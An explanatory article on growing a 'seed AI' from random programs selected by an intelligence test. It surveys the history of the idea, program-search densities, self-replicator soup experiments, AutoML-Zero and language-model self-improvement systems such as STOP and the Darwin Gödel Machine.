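# Seed AI grown from random programs and selected by an intelligence test

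## The proposal and the ideas behind it

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that starts with modest ability and becomes more capable by improving its own program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who coined the term, assumed that people would design the first version carefully. In August 2007, a blogger with a small site about seed AI suggested a start that would take much less design work. The first version would print random symbols, its output would be run as new programs, and an intelligence test would find any that happened to be good.

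The proposal has four steps:

1. Write a program that produces random output. This is the seed.
2. Measure its intelligence. As the only program so far, it is also the most intelligent one.
3. Run the best program's output as new programs, test each of them, and give the results back to the program that wrote them.
4. When a new program beats the best result so far, let it take over the writing, and return to step 3.

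Steps 3 and 4 make up the loop. The program currently writing other programs is the generator, and the programs it prints are candidates. The test gives each candidate a numerical score, and promoting a candidate means making it the new generator. The blogger took intelligence to mean prediction, planning and pattern recognition, and thought the experiment would be fairly simple if somebody first built a reasonably fast test of it.

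### One round on a toy machine

A program is a string of symbols, and what the string does depends on the machine that runs it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer whose rules the experimenter chooses. Here is a very small one. It has a single memory cell, which holds a digit from 0 to 3 and starts at 0, and the same four digits serve as its instructions:

- 0: read the next digit of the input into the cell, or stop if none is left
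- 1: add one to the cell (3 wraps round to 0)
- 2: print the cell
- 3: go back to the first symbol of the program

The program 0123 therefore reads a digit, adds one, prints the result and starts again. Given 1 2 3 0, it prints 2 3 0 1. Every string of these digits is a valid program. *12:50, press Return* (2007) describes a first run that September, for which the blogger used a virtual machine with the same property.

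Suppose the test consists of twenty short sequences, such as 2 2 2 2 or 0 1 2 3. The last digit a program prints counts as its guess at what comes next. A random guess is right one time in four, so the seed should score about 5. Say it scores exactly 5 and then prints 3 1 1 0 2 2 1 2 0 2 3 1, which the experimenter cuts into three candidates of four symbols each.

The first, 3110, keeps jumping back to its own first symbol until it reaches the step limit, a cap on the number of instructions a candidate may execute, and it scores 0. The second, 2212, prints 0, 0, 1 whatever the input, so it guesses 1 every time and scores perhaps 4. The third, 0231, reads a digit, prints it and starts over, so its final symbol never runs. In effect, it guesses that the last digit will repeat, which is correct for 2 2 2 2 and a few others, and it scores, say, 8. The seed receives all three scores but cannot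 use them because it is only a source of noise, and 0231 replaces it.

Round two goes badly. A generator's input is the scores of its candidates, and 0231 copies its input, so the experimenter is now running strings of scores as programs. These strings vary much less than random noise. The problem is not limited to this toy example. The test measures how well a program predicts digits, but programs that do well are then used to write other programs. The proposal depends on the hope that a good enough test would measure something that carries over from predicting digits to writing programs.

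### Where the idea comes from

The post explicitly assumes that once people can make a program intelligent enough, they can also get it to improve itself gradually. The classic argument for this comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

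Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human designer, and does not explain how to build one. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which an instructor would teach somewhat as one teaches a child. Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, pointed out that if humans can build an AI that is their equal, that AI could build another equal, but it does not follow that either humans or the AI could keep improving themselves without limit.

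The term "seed AI" came later. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message of 24 November 1999, said he had invented it. He was replying to Rob Harris, who had likened seed AI to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could develop nanotechnology. Harris answered that the term had come up on a philosophy list about eight months earlier, apparently as a flashy name for artificial life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, replied that he had published it before then, and that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with a completely different meaning. The 2007 proposal is closer to Harris's understanding of the term than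 to Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky (2002) later ruled out that reading in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, writing that seed AI is not a way round the problem of general intelligence by "bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". He argued that, to a deliberate designer, evolution is design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero, and that someone building an AI has no reason to settle for that. He also distinguished two kinds of self-improvement. In the weak kind, a fixed process works on a growing stock of material, as human brains of constant design have worked on culture. In the strong kind, the improvements also improve the process that produces them.

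The 2007 loop fits this scheme awkwardly. It is strong in form because promotion replaces the improver, but it starts from the sort of core that Yudkowsky thought nobody could rely on. He argued against such a core on design grounds, without experimental evidence, and running the loop is one way to test his argument.

A closer precursor is the "child machine" of Turing (1950), who suggested building a simple learning machine, teaching it, seeing how well it learns, and then trying another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can find the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. The 2007 loop lacks this advantage because it uses a test to judge programs and, at least until the first promotion,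 noise to change them.

### Searching among programs

The search space is the set of all programs that a generator might print. The toy machine has 4⁴ = 256 programs of four symbols and about 1.1 trillion of twenty. The number is far larger for a modern neural network. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) considers a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that stored them all.

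Random search draws programs independently and keeps the best. If a share *p* of the programs in the space can do a job, called the density, random search needs an average of 1/*p* draws to find one. For example, exactly three of the 256 four-symbol programs (0123, 1203 and 2013) print a final digit one greater than the input's last digit, whatever the input, so finding one takes 256/3, or about 85, draws on average. As long as the generator is pure noise, the loop is just a random search.

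Turing compared random search with trying the possibilities in order, using the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while random draws, which can repeat, take 149 on average. Turing still preferred random search for a learning machine. He reasoned that there are probably very many satisfactory forms of behaviour, and that an orderly search may first have to go through an enormous block of possibilities that contains none.

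Evolutionary search makes small random changes to the programs that have scored best so far. For example, a random symbol can be inserted into the copier, 0231, in twenty ways, one of which puts a 1 after the 0 and gives 01231, a program that adds one. Copiers are also more common than programs that add one, making up 14 of the 256 four-symbol programs. Drawing programs at random until a copier turns up, and then making random insertions in it, takes fewer than 40 trials on average, compared with 85 for random search alone.

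That saving depends on the test. If every question were a counting sequence like 0 1 2 3, the copier would score nothing, so the search would not favor it.

Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given thing. The endless sequence 0 1 2 3 0 1 2 3 … comes from the toy program 213, whose three two-bit symbols mean print, add one and start again, so its description length on this machine is six bits. A thousand random digits will almost always need about two thousand bits or more, because they have no pattern. Description length depends on the machine, but the choice of machine matters less as the pattern gets longer. Random bits form a particular program of *n* bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in 64 for 213, and each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries.

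The proposal therefore depends heavily on how short an intelligent program can be. According to the 2007 post, intelligence might have a compact formula, as electromagnetism has Maxwell's equations, in which case people could look for the formula and skip the seed. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another. If he is right, random generation will never produce the whole program at once, and the loop needs a series of intermediate programs, each within reach of the one before and each with a better score. Yudkowsky's criticism of evolution applies to this series too: blind selection finds a thousand separate improvements far more easily than two changes that help together but do harm alone.

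Another objection, from a commenter on the post, was that programs produced by a generator, and not by experience of the world, would predict no better than chance. Selection partly answers this, because scores on a test built on real data carry some information about that data. But a score between 0 and 20 carries at most log₂ 21 bits, or about 4.4. Turing had seen the same difficulty in teaching by reward and punishment alone, and wanted other channels of communication between teacher and pupil.

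### Difficulty against ability

A more intelligent program is probably harder to improve, but it is also better at improving programs. The blogger conceded that nobody knew whether the difficulty of improvement would grow much faster than the ability to improve, but saw reasonable hope that the process would go on indefinitely or converge on a single best formula.

Whether the loop can keep improving depends on *p*ₖ, the chance that a candidate from the *k*-th generator beats the best score so far. The next promotion takes 1/*p*ₖ candidates on average. Each promotion raises the score to beat, which lowers *p*ₖ, while a better generator raises *p*ₖ. If 1/*p*ₖ keeps growing steeply, the loop effectively stalls. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps to build its successor, and the successor then needs less work for the next improvement of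 similar size or gets a bigger one from the same resources. The paper's criterion for recursive self-improvement is that such gains continue along a sequence of systems, so a single lucky promotion would not meet it.

Economists ask a similar question about research as a whole. If the level of technology, *A*, improves at a rate *cA*^ε with the number of researchers held fixed, its proportional growth rate is *cA*^(ε−1), which rises with *A* only if ε is greater than 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this as the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and reports that ε is well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

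AI software might be different, but the data are inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates a related measure of returns, also with a threshold of 1, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and are based on poor data about research input and output.

Faster progress is weaker evidence than it looks. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an estimate that the AI company Anthropic commissioned from the evaluator METR. Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace, and METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, it only concerns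 how fast progress is in calendar time. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can accelerate even as each improvement takes more work, because more work gets done at once.

Trammell argues that research effort speeds progress only as far as people or machines can divide it into useful tasks and do them in parallel. In the loop, a thousand computers can score a thousand candidates at once, but the third generator cannot print anything until the second has found it.

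### What a builder has to decide

Anyone who wants to run the experiment has seven decisions to make:

1. The language and the virtual machine. How do random symbols become programs, and how rare is a program that works?
2. The seed. Should the loop start from noise, or from a language model, a system that has already learned from a great deal of human text and code?
3. The test. Which problems can a program sit without human help, and what would a high score on them mean?
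4. Running time. How many steps does each candidate get, and how many repeat tests does it take to tell a good candidate from a lucky one?
5. Feedback. What does the generator receive about the scores of its candidates, and can it make any use of it?
6. Promotion. Is the top score enough, or must a candidate also show that it can write good programs?
7. The final check. Has the loop produced a more intelligent program, or one that has learned the test?

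## Turning random output into programs and estimating how rarely one works

### A machine that runs any string

A program is a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255 that represent instructions or data. Random bytes seldom run for long on an ordinary computer before crashing, because the processor reaches a number that represents no instruction or an instruction that tries to access memory outside the program.

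The builders of the first 2007 run avoided this with their virtual machine. As *12:50, press Return* explains, most bytes on an x86 processor, the kind in most personal computers of the time, are meaningless and cause errors that are slow to handle. On the virtual machine, as on the toy one, every sequence is valid and no instruction can fail. Programs sit in a circular buffer, where the first memory cell follows the last, so they cannot run off the end.

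Simulating each instruction in software is much slower than running machine code, but the builders judged that avoiding the errors was worth the lost speed. They expected running machine code directly to be better for a generator good enough to write it validly. Their first run started from noise and took about 15 seconds to promote a program, and rather longer to promote another. They could not yet inspect the promoted programs, so the speed may only mean that the test was easy.

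A forgiving machine also makes working programs more common. If meaningless bytes do nothing instead of causing a crash, a few good instructions can still work among them. If half of all byte values were fatal, a run of 20 random bytes would survive only about once in a million tries (2²⁰), and even then it might do nothing useful.

Builders can also make a real instruction set tolerate random code. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) ran random programs on a simulated Z80, an 8-bit processor from the 1970s. It wrapped every memory address to fit the 32 bytes available, so a request for address 40 went to address 8.

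### Programs that never stop

The toy program 3110 clearly never stops, but no method can detect every program that runs for ever. Computer scientists call this the halting problem, and the proof goes back to Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a checker could predict, for every program, whether it would ever stop. Somebody could then write a program that applies the checker to its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

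In principle, limited memory makes it possible to detect a program that will never stop, because such a program must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there. But 128 bytes of memory have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible states, so the first repeat may take far too long to occur.

Builders therefore set a step limit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues allowed 256 instructions for their Z80 programs and 8,192 symbols for programs in the language they studied most. Any limit will cut off some slow but good programs, but a builder can reduce that loss by dividing running time unequally among programs. A program that reaches the limit may also have already done its work. In one example from *Computational Life*, a program copies itself in an endless loop and finishes the copy long before the limit stops it.

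### From density to waiting time

The average wait of 1/*p* draws, where *p* is the density, follows from one equation. Let *T* be the average number of draws until the first success. The first draw always costs one. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the search is back where it started, with *T* draws still to go on average. So

*T* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*T*, which gives *T* = 1/*p*.

Individual searches vary widely around this average. The chance of finding nothing in *n* draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. About 37% of searches have found nothing after 1/*p* draws, and about 5% have found nothing after 3/*p* draws. A builder who gives up after the average number of draws will therefore fail more than a third of the time, even when the space contains good programs.

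If a job needs *k* particular bits to be right and the other bits do not matter, a draw works with probability *p* = 2⁻ᵏ, and the average wait is 2ᵏ draws. Requiring ten more bits multiplies the wait by about a thousand. Conversely, if the measured wait is *T* draws, the job is as hard as guessing log₂ *T* bits.

The density also depends on how the generator draws its programs. If it prints useful symbols more often than useless ones, a larger share of its programs will work, even though the language is the same. So for a generator that is not pure noise, *p* is the chance that its next program works.

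### Self-copying programs in a random soup

Self-copying is one of the few tasks for which researchers have measured how often random code succeeds. It usually takes several instructions working together, so its frequency gives some idea of how rare useful code is. Self-copying is not intelligence, however, and the loop would make no progress if a generator only printed copies of itself.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did most of their experiments in BFF, an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language. BFF has ten instructions. Four move one of two pointers left or right, two add or subtract one from the byte under the first pointer, two copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and two mark the ends of a loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing when executed, although zero also signals the machine to leave a loop. Program and data share the same memory,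 so a program can rewrite itself or its neighbour.

A program of 64 uniformly random bytes holds 64 × 10/256 = 2.5 instructions on average. About 8% of such programs hold none, and about one in ten holds five or more. The basic copying loop in the published example has five instructions: start the loop, move the writing pointer left, copy a byte, move the reading pointer right, and go back. The loop writes its copy in reverse, which would normally ruin the copy, but the example reads the same in both directions.

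For the main experiment, the researchers filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. In each round, or epoch, programs met in random pairs. The computer joined each pair into one 128-byte strip, ran it, cut it in half and put both halves back. It also changed a few bytes at random. Nothing scored or selected the programs. The researchers detected success by compressing the whole soup, because random bytes hardly compress, while thousands of copies of one program compress very well.

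Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To test whether the copiers had been there from the start, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found takeovers in only three. That was long enough for a copier to spread, since 22% of runs had a takeover within 128 epochs when the researchers planted one hand-written copier in each soup. With no random changes and a fixed pattern of pairings, about half of the long runs still had a takeover. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

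### How much the language matters

The same group tried other languages, with very different results. In a variant of Forth, a language that keeps its working data on a stack, a single byte can copy itself to the start of the neighbouring program. About 512 programs in a random soup of 131,072 would begin with that byte. Self-copying programs took over in nearly every Forth run within 1,000 epochs.

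By contrast, random soups stayed random through billions of executions in both the standard version of SUBLEQ and a modified one, although a planted self-copier often took over quickly. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. The shortest self-copier that the researchers could write took 60 bytes in the standard version and 25 in the modified one. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random search would need 2²⁰⁰ draws on average, or about 10⁶⁰. Some of those bytes can probably vary, but the variation would have to be enormous to make the search feasible.

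SUBLEQ can express any computation that a computer can perform, given enough memory, but that property alone does not make a language suitable for random search. It does not even guarantee that programs can copy themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a cellular automaton (a row of cells that update by a fixed local rule) that can run any program but cannot support self-replication beyond trivial copying. Its computing elements halt when they come close to each other or enter a cell that another has marked, so although each can compute alone, none can pass on the information needed to build a copy.

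However, a density of zero at the start does not always rule out later success. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) describes a small machine language whose starting mixture contains only three kinds of symbol, which are not enough to write a self-copier, so the initial chance of finding one is zero. But some programs in the mixture change symbols into other kinds, and self-copiers can then form. The language was designed to have this property, so the example proves only that such cases are possible.

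### Counting the copiers directly

In July 2026 an overlapping team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), returned to the 2024 result. In *BFF*, they could recognise a self-copier before it took over. Their detector runs a program next to random bytes, takes what it wrote there, runs that next to fresh random bytes, and repeats this for five generations. It does this in several independent chains and counts how many of the 64 bytes come out the same in at least three of them. It classifies the program as a self-copier if at least 48 do.

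With this detector, the team compared the soup with plain random sampling, mostly in a dialect of BFF that has a single copy instruction:

| How the programs arose | Programs tested per self-copier |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random bytes | 2.9 × 10⁷ |
| The soup, with programs interacting | 5 × 10⁶ |
| Random bytes, at the frequencies the soup wrote shortly before a takeover | 1.7 × 10⁶ |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 4.5 × 10⁵ |
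| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 9.4 × 10⁴ |

The soup needed about a sixth as many programs as uniform sampling. But random sampling overtook it as soon as the bytes came in better proportions, and the best hand-tuned version needed about one fiftieth as many programs as the soup. (The paper gives a factor of 25, which matches a count of interactions, each of which changes two programs.)

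This corrects the 2024 paper on one point. The earlier experiments recorded takeovers, which require a copier both to appear and to spread. Spreading needs interaction, because programs that never meet cannot overwrite each other. But Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search for the first copier. They also limited the joining of copied pieces into longer combinations by cancelling interactions that did this. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat later under the stricter limits, but the limits stopped them from taking over.

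A density of one copier per 2.9 × 10⁷ programs supports the 2024 finding about the starting soup. If the density is similar in the dialect used in 2024, a soup of 131,072 programs would contain a copier at the start in about one run in 220, which is consistent with the three early takeovers in 1,000 runs.

The hand tuning added surprisingly little knowledge. It shortened the wait by a factor of about 300, which is worth 8.3 bits. Six of those bits came from knowing which byte values are instructions and printing them half the time, so that a program holds about 32 of them instead of two or three. The other 2.3 came from knowing that the two programs in a pair lie 64 bytes apart, which was useful because a byte of 64 could help set the pointers that far apart in these experiments. A generator in the 2007 loop could make the same gain by printing some symbols more often than others, without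 understanding programming.

Making small random changes to programs worked less well than drawing new ones. When the team changed each byte with a probability of one in 100 and tested again, uniform sampling needed 4.4 × 10⁸ programs per copier, 15 times as many as with new draws. On average, fewer than one byte per program changed between tests, so most of the programs tested were almost identical to ones that had already failed. Evolutionary search also makes small changes, but it uses a score to choose which programs to change.

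### From random instructions to a learning rule

The best-known measurement of what a score adds comes from *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google project whose candidates were machine-learning programs. Each candidate had three lists of instructions: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the right answer. The instructions were ordinary mathematical operations such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine, with no derivatives and nothing specific to machine learning.

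An early task was linear regression, in which a program must learn from examples to predict a number as a weighted sum of eight others. The target was to beat a hand-written program that used gradient descent, the standard method of gradually adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Random search found an acceptable program about once in 10⁷ tries. For other simple tasks, acceptable programs were as rare as one in 10¹².

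Even these densities depended on the researchers allowing only the operations that a known solution needed and fixing the lengths of the three lists to match that solution.

The evolutionary search kept a population of programs. At each step it picked ten at random, copied the best one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program. On linear regression it was five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. This fits the idea that evolutionary search can build on intermediate programs.

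The next task, predicting the output of a small neural network with random weights, called the teacher, was too hard for random search. When programs were scored on one teacher, evolution produced a program that computed the same function as the teacher but had the teacher's weights written into its code, so it had learned nothing that would help with another network. When programs were scored on 100 teachers, fixed weights could not work for all of them, and evolution found a program that learned the weights from examples. It learned by backpropagation, the usual way to work out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error.

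The search started with more knowledge than accounts of this result often suggest. The paper's introduction describes the run as starting from empty programs, but according to its supplement, the run started from random programs of fixed length that used only operations found in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The prediction list had three instructions, chosen from three operations, and the learning list had nine, chosen from eight. The researchers' later experiments allowed 58 operations in each list. For twelve instructions, using the smaller sets of operations cut the number of possible sequences by a factor of about 4 × 10¹¹, equivalent to more than 38 bits of knowledge.

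The later experiments did start from empty programs. They used small image-recognition tasks, such as telling apart pictures of two kinds of object, and ran on 10,000 processor cores. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes not used during the search. After the researchers tuned the constants in both, the best evolved program correctly classified 84.1% of the final test images, compared with 82.2% for the network. The evolved program contained several techniques that people already used, including averaging the weights during training.

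This result also took a lot of engineering. The search recognised programs that behaved identically and reused their scores, stopped weak ones early, and cut off any that ran four times as long as an ordinary network. In a smaller version of the experiment, none of 30 basic searches beat a plain neural network. About half did after the addition of the duplicate check, early stopping, exchanges between separate populations and a second set of images.

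Since then, many program searches have used a trained language model to propose changes, but work from random code has continued. A recent soup experiment clearly tests whether intermediate programs matter. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with about 524,000 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided into 32 populations. Each population had to calculate its own polynomial, a formula such as *x*² + 3*x*. The Z80 cannot multiply in one instruction, so programs had to build multiplication out of loops.

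Answering correctly on three inputs raised a program's chance of being chosen for an interaction from 30% to 100%, but to spread, the program also needed working code for copying itself. Over a million epochs, programs that both answered correctly and copied themselves emerged from the random start.

The first copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for a calculation, and the number of polynomials solved fell as they took over. That number recovered after a more compact copier replaced them. In the 2007 loop, a fixed program length could likewise leave too little room for two useful abilities.

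Populations evolved in isolation on a single hard polynomial consistently failed to solve it, even when Cicala and colleagues rewarded partial progress. They reliably solved the hard polynomials only when about 5% of pairings were between programs from different populations. Code that solved an easier polynomial could then spread and become the starting point for a harder one. This is a reason for a builder of the loop to give the test some easy problems that share parts of their solutions with hard ones.

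### What a search costs

Real and colleagues report that their system tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core. At the higher speed, one core would test 10¹² programs in 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years, and 10,000 cores would take under three hours. The table assumes 10,000 programs a second per core for the other densities too, although real speeds depend on the language and the test.

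| Job | Average draws | Equivalent bits | Time on one core | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copier in BFF, hand-tuned sampling | 9.4 × 10⁴ | 16.5 | 9 seconds | Knierim and colleagues |
| Linear regression, restricted operations | 10⁷ | 23.3 | 17 minutes | Real and colleagues |
| Self-copier in BFF, uniform sampling | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 24.8 | 48 minutes | Knierim and colleagues |
| Rarest simple learning task | 10¹² | 39.9 | 3.2 years | Real and colleagues |
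| Self-copier in modified SUBLEQ, if all 25 bytes must be exact | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 200 | 5 × 10⁴⁸ years | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |

A thousand times as many processors would add only ten bits to the length of program the search can find in the same time. On the original hardware, if a job needs one more correct instruction from a set of 58, the 3.2 years become about 184 years, before counting the choice of what the instruction should act on.

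None of these tasks requires anything close to general intelligence, and nobody has measured the density of generally intelligent programs in any language. The closest thing to an estimate of how much search would be needed comes from evolution, the only blind search known to have produced human intelligence.

### The cost of repeating natural evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They started from about 10¹⁹ insects alive at a time, assumed each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals. That makes 10²⁵ neurons, and they proposed simulating a billion years of their evolution in one year of computing.

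The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each simulated second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. Shulman and Bostrom allowed for models both simpler and more detailed than these, and estimated 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for the whole year. (Multiplying their stated inputs gives a lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶.

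An engineer could avoid much of evolution's work. Natural selection acts mostly on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought a better-designed search might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to choose between those figures. But their total leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which would increase it.

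The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020 as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the world. The forecast used six comparisons with biology, called anchors. Under the evolution anchor, as Epoch AI summarizes it, training such an AI would take as much computation as was performed over all of evolution since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, each performing 10⁴ operations per second, about as many as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

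Later estimates differ mainly over what a computer would have to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects several of them. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10⁶⁰ operations. Another method calculates how many operations all the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered. At the greatest efficiency that physics allows, it gives 10⁴⁵. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human body instead and got 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. They offer this as an upper bound, which holds only if the rest of nature computes no more efficiently than people do.

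Cotra's forecast is out of date for a different reason. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra expected better algorithms to make each unit of computing about 30% more effective every year, while the real figure was about 200%. The evolution anchor had little influence on the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors largely cancelled out. But better algorithms could also make its estimate of 10⁴¹ operations out of date, because that estimate assumes one way of searching.

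The number of trials is as informative as the number of operations. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. If each had been an independent random draw, we could expect that many trials to get about 100 to 133 particular bits right, or at most 17 bytes. The human genome holds about six billion bits. Much of it may not matter, but it is hard to avoid Baum's conclusion that evolution cannot have worked by brute force. It depended on a long series of intermediate forms, each good enough to survive.

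Such a series may still be hard to find. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore weak evidence that a second attempt of the same size would succeed. To allow for this, one revision listed by Ahuja and Schmidt raises Cotra's figure by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷.

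## Starting from a trained language model instead of random output

A builder can skip most of the blind search by using a seed that calls a trained language model instead of printing random symbols. The seed can send the model a program with a prompt to improve it, then run whatever comes back. Since the seed is also a program, it can send its own code.

Earlier self-improving systems had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or raw network settings. As Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a language model drastically narrows that search. What the model has learned sits in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the systems below never change the weights. They change only the scaffold, which is the code around the model: its instructions, tools, memory and working procedure. (Many papers call this the harness.)

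| Step in the 2007 loop | With a language model |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a program that prints random symbols | Gone. A person writes a short working program that calls the model. |
| 2. Score the seed | Unchanged. |
| 3. Run its output as programs and return the scores | Survives. The output is usually an edit to an existing program, and the generator can read an explanation of the score or a record of what went wrong. |
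| 4. Promote a candidate that beats the best score | Varies. Some systems promote nearly every new version, and others keep many generators in use. The model itself usually stays the same. |

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues presented an early system of this kind. Its seed was an "improver" a few lines long. The improver took a program and a way to score it, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for several better versions, scored them and returned the best. They contrasted this with older work that picked programs at random or listed them in order, without using any description of the goal. The improver could include such a description in its request to GPT-4.

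The improver then worked on its own code. Write *I*(*u*, *s*) for the program that improver *I* produces from a starting program *s* when the score is *u*. The improver's own score over *n* practice tasks is the average

*û*(*I*) = (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ(*I*(*u*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ)),

and each round computes a new improver, *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁). This avoids a weakness of the toy loop, where a program won promotion for predicting digits and then had to write programs. Here a program wins promotion for improving other programs, although improving a puzzle solver may still differ from improving an improver.

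The practice task was to learn a hidden rule that checks whether certain positions in a ten-bit string hold an odd number of ones, from examples that included some wrong answers. With GPT-4, the seed improver produced programs that were about 61% accurate. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on fresh examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. For comparison, a hand-written improver that kept building on its best version reached 64.2%, and a single attempt without scoring reached 57.7% when it ran without errors.

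One improved improver also beat the seed on five tasks that were not used to develop it. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with many conditions to satisfy at once, the score rose from the seed's 21.2% to 75.1%. On a problem about where to place facilities, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

With weaker models, the same loop lowered average performance. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least three percentage points. With Mixtral, an openly available model, performance fell more slowly than with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had started at 65%, ahead of GPT-4, so the seed's score was a poor guide to how well it would improve itself.

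GPT-4 mostly generated standard search methods, such as keeping several good versions and extending each. It also often produced evolutionary searches. Many of these changed random characters or lines of code, which Zelikman and colleagues considered extremely unlikely to work. The reasonable ones used the language model to make the changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read and edit files and run commands until it finishes a programming task. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for coding agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

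The main test was a subset of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the agent gets a real software project and a description of a fault, and hidden tests check the repair. A second benchmark, Polyglot, has exercises in six programming languages. The whole design depends on the assumption that a better score means a better generator, because changing an agent's code is itself a programming task.

The seed used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite files but only as a whole. Each round went as follows:

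1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few working offspring.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a failed task and suggested one general improvement.
3. The parent made that change to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent tried ten tasks. If it could still edit code, it tried fifty more, and the best agents went on to a total of 200.
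5. Every agent that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained a tool for editing part of a file and the ability to make several attempts at a task and ask a model to choose between them. Another change made the agent start again if it had edited only the project's tests and none of the faulty code.

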